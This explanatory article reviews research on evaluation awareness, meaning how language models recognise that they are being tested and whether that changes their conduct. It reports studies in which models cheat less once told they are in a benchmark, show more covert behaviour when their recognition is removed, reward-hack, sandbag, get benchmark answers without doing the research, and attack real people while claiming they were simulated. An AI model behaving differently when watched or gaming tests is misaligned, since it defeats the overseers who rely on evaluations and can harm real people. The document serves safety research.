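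On Claude models, the two changes together reduced mentions of being in a test by a median of 47.3%, compared with 21.7% for the new instructions alone and 37.2% for the classifier alone. These are relative reductions, so a model that had mentioned tests in 40% of transcripts would still do so in about 21% with both changes. Anthropic expected unspoken recognition to fall too, but had no firm evidence of how much.

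Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured realism with the "realism win rate", which is how often an LLM judge picks an audit as more realistic than a real interaction. If the judge can't tell them apart, the audit should win 50% of the time. In audits for reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's grading without doing what the task intended, the average win rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the researchers supplied the auditor with system prompts, tool descriptions and code from real deployments.

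*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) had the auditor's messages criticised and revised before the target saw them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, four parallel sets of two revisions at every turn raised the win rate from 10% to 26%, and the rate also rose for the other three targets. A second method ran the target inside a coding agent's scaffold to match the surroundings of a deployed agent.

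In both studies, the judge still picked the real interaction at least two-thirds of the time. The judge may also notice different things than the target does, so a high win rate wouldn't guarantee that the target was unaware of the test.

Another approach starts from a real transcript. *Probing agent overeagerness* uses public coding sessions in which nothing went wrong and has the auditor continue them. The target then sees a real history, though the auditor still has to invent the rest of the session.

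### What a model writes, answers and represents

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model's reasoning or reply mentions a test. The rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) includes hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" and comments about being in a sandbox, so a stricter rubric would give a lower rate for the same transcripts.

Counting how often models mention a test also misses cases where they recognise one but don't say so. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) calls such counts a lower bound. It cites research in which models that don't reason in writing mentioned a test less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour didn't clearly suggest they were unaware of being tested. The benchmark instead shows models transcripts and asks whether each comes from a test.

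An earlier benchmark asked nine models whether each of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from a test. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. However, the question itself suggests to the model that the transcript might be a test. A model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider the possibility while it works.

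Researchers can also look inside the model with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers the model computes while it processes text. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale at the best layer. But a probe may have learned to detect a prompt's format. If the test prompts were multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts were emails, the probe could tell them apart even if the model did not recognise the test.

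To check these methods, researchers need cases where they already know whether the model recognised the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to output a marker when it recognises a test, even if its reasoning doesn't mention one. Researchers can use the marker to label each prompt. But the training may create a form of recognition that differs from the one in ordinary models.

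### What the latest figures mean

In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model chooses to behave, in 96% of cases. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, published its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and 凤凰网 also reported the figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

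A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and how often it raises the possibility in tests doesn't by itself show how well it recognises them. A model that raised it in 96% of tests and 90% of real conversations would be doing so mostly out of habit, whereas one that raised it in 96% of tests and only 2% of real conversations would be recognising tests very well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the two rates for a new model called Beam. Except in tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, Beam mentioned tests about as often in safety evaluations as in deployment. The report notes that a model that doesn't mention a test may still be aware of it.

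Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 comes from the model's internal signals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each audit, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the signals link the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

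The 43% and the 96% measure different things in different tests, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A judge's reading of internal signals can suggest that recognition influenced a choice, but to confirm it, researchers would have to change the model's recognition of the test and see whether the choice changes too.

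### Whether recognition changes behaviour

If models were hiding bad behaviour because they recognised the tests, more realistic tests should reveal more of it. So far they haven't done so consistently. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in reward hacking despite the large rise in realism. The revised audits in *Improving Evaluation Realism* produced less concerning behaviour than a baseline that used the same amount of computation. *Petri 2.0* found broadly similar rates of misaligned behaviour for most models, but several took unrequested action less often.

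Anthropic's researchers read the *Petri 2.0* transcripts and found that some targets had missed or ignored the subtler temptations, a likely reason for that drop. If an agent never opens the incriminating file, the audit can't show what it would have done with the contents. The audits were also still easy to distinguish from real use, so these studies can't rule out hidden misbehaviour.

Experiments that change awareness more directly have found clear effects in some models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a discussion published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one by Apollo Research. The researchers took reasoning in which a model recognised that it was being tested and removed that recognition. Covert behaviour then increased, which is good evidence that awareness had made the model look safer than it was.

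A small experiment in November 2026 suggests the same about one newer model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts agents to cheat, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

| Share of runs with cheating | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
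| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line had little effect on Fable 5.1 but a large effect on Fable 5.2. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison uses only one environment, chosen because it had shown the most telling change in an earlier version of the experiment. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, although it had hardly cheated in most of the environments designed to tempt it. A low rate of cheating on obvious temptations is therefore weak evidence of honesty elsewhere.

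Distortion can also make a model look worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents at OpenAI respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing.

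Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect purposes having opposite effects. For example, an agent might treat a warning as a puzzle to solve because it thinks the test is about persistence. This effect could also explain Fable 5.2's response to peralice's line, which mentioned behaviour and so revealed part of the purpose. The real situations in OpenAI's study were comparable but not identical, so differences between the tasks may account for some of the gap.

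Results also differ between tests with similar designs. Ivanov, who built a highly realistic alignment benchmark, reports that making it less realistic didn't change models' behaviour, while a similar change in another paper did. A high rate of recognition is therefore a reason to doubt a test's result, but it doesn't show the size or direction of the error.

A model's statement that it thought everything was simulated doesn't excuse what it did, either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which the model tried to attack real people unconnected to its evaluation. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such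 behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible when deciding whether a failure is possible, but OpenAI's results suggest that a failure may not occur as often in use as it does in tests, or may occur more often.

### What an agent can do and what it chooses to do

Gaia2 and AppWorld mainly test what an agent can do. An agent that recognises such a test usually has no reason to act differently, because it is meant to try hard both in the test and for a real user. If it updates 40 contacts correctly, it has shown that it can do so, even if it knew it was being tested.

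Recognition can still distort tests of ability. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a benchmark for finding obscure information on the web and obtained the answers without doing the intended research, which makes its score too high. A model could also lower its score by deliberately doing badly, for instance on a test of a dangerous skill. New tasks with private answers address the inflated scores but not deliberate underperformance.

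Models that recognise a test are a greater problem when the test examines what an agent chooses to do, as Petri's do, because the aim is to learn how the agent acts when it believes the consequences are real. If an agent refuses to deceive a customer it recognises as simulated, the test shows that it can refuse, but not that it would refuse to deceive a real customer.

A developer doesn't have to stop an agent from recognising a test if the agent behaves the same way whether or not it does, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. An easy way to check is to run each scenario with and without a statement of its purpose. A difference in behaviour, like Fable 5.2's, shows that the score depends on what the agent believes. Matching behaviour is harder to interpret, because the agent may have recognised the test both times.
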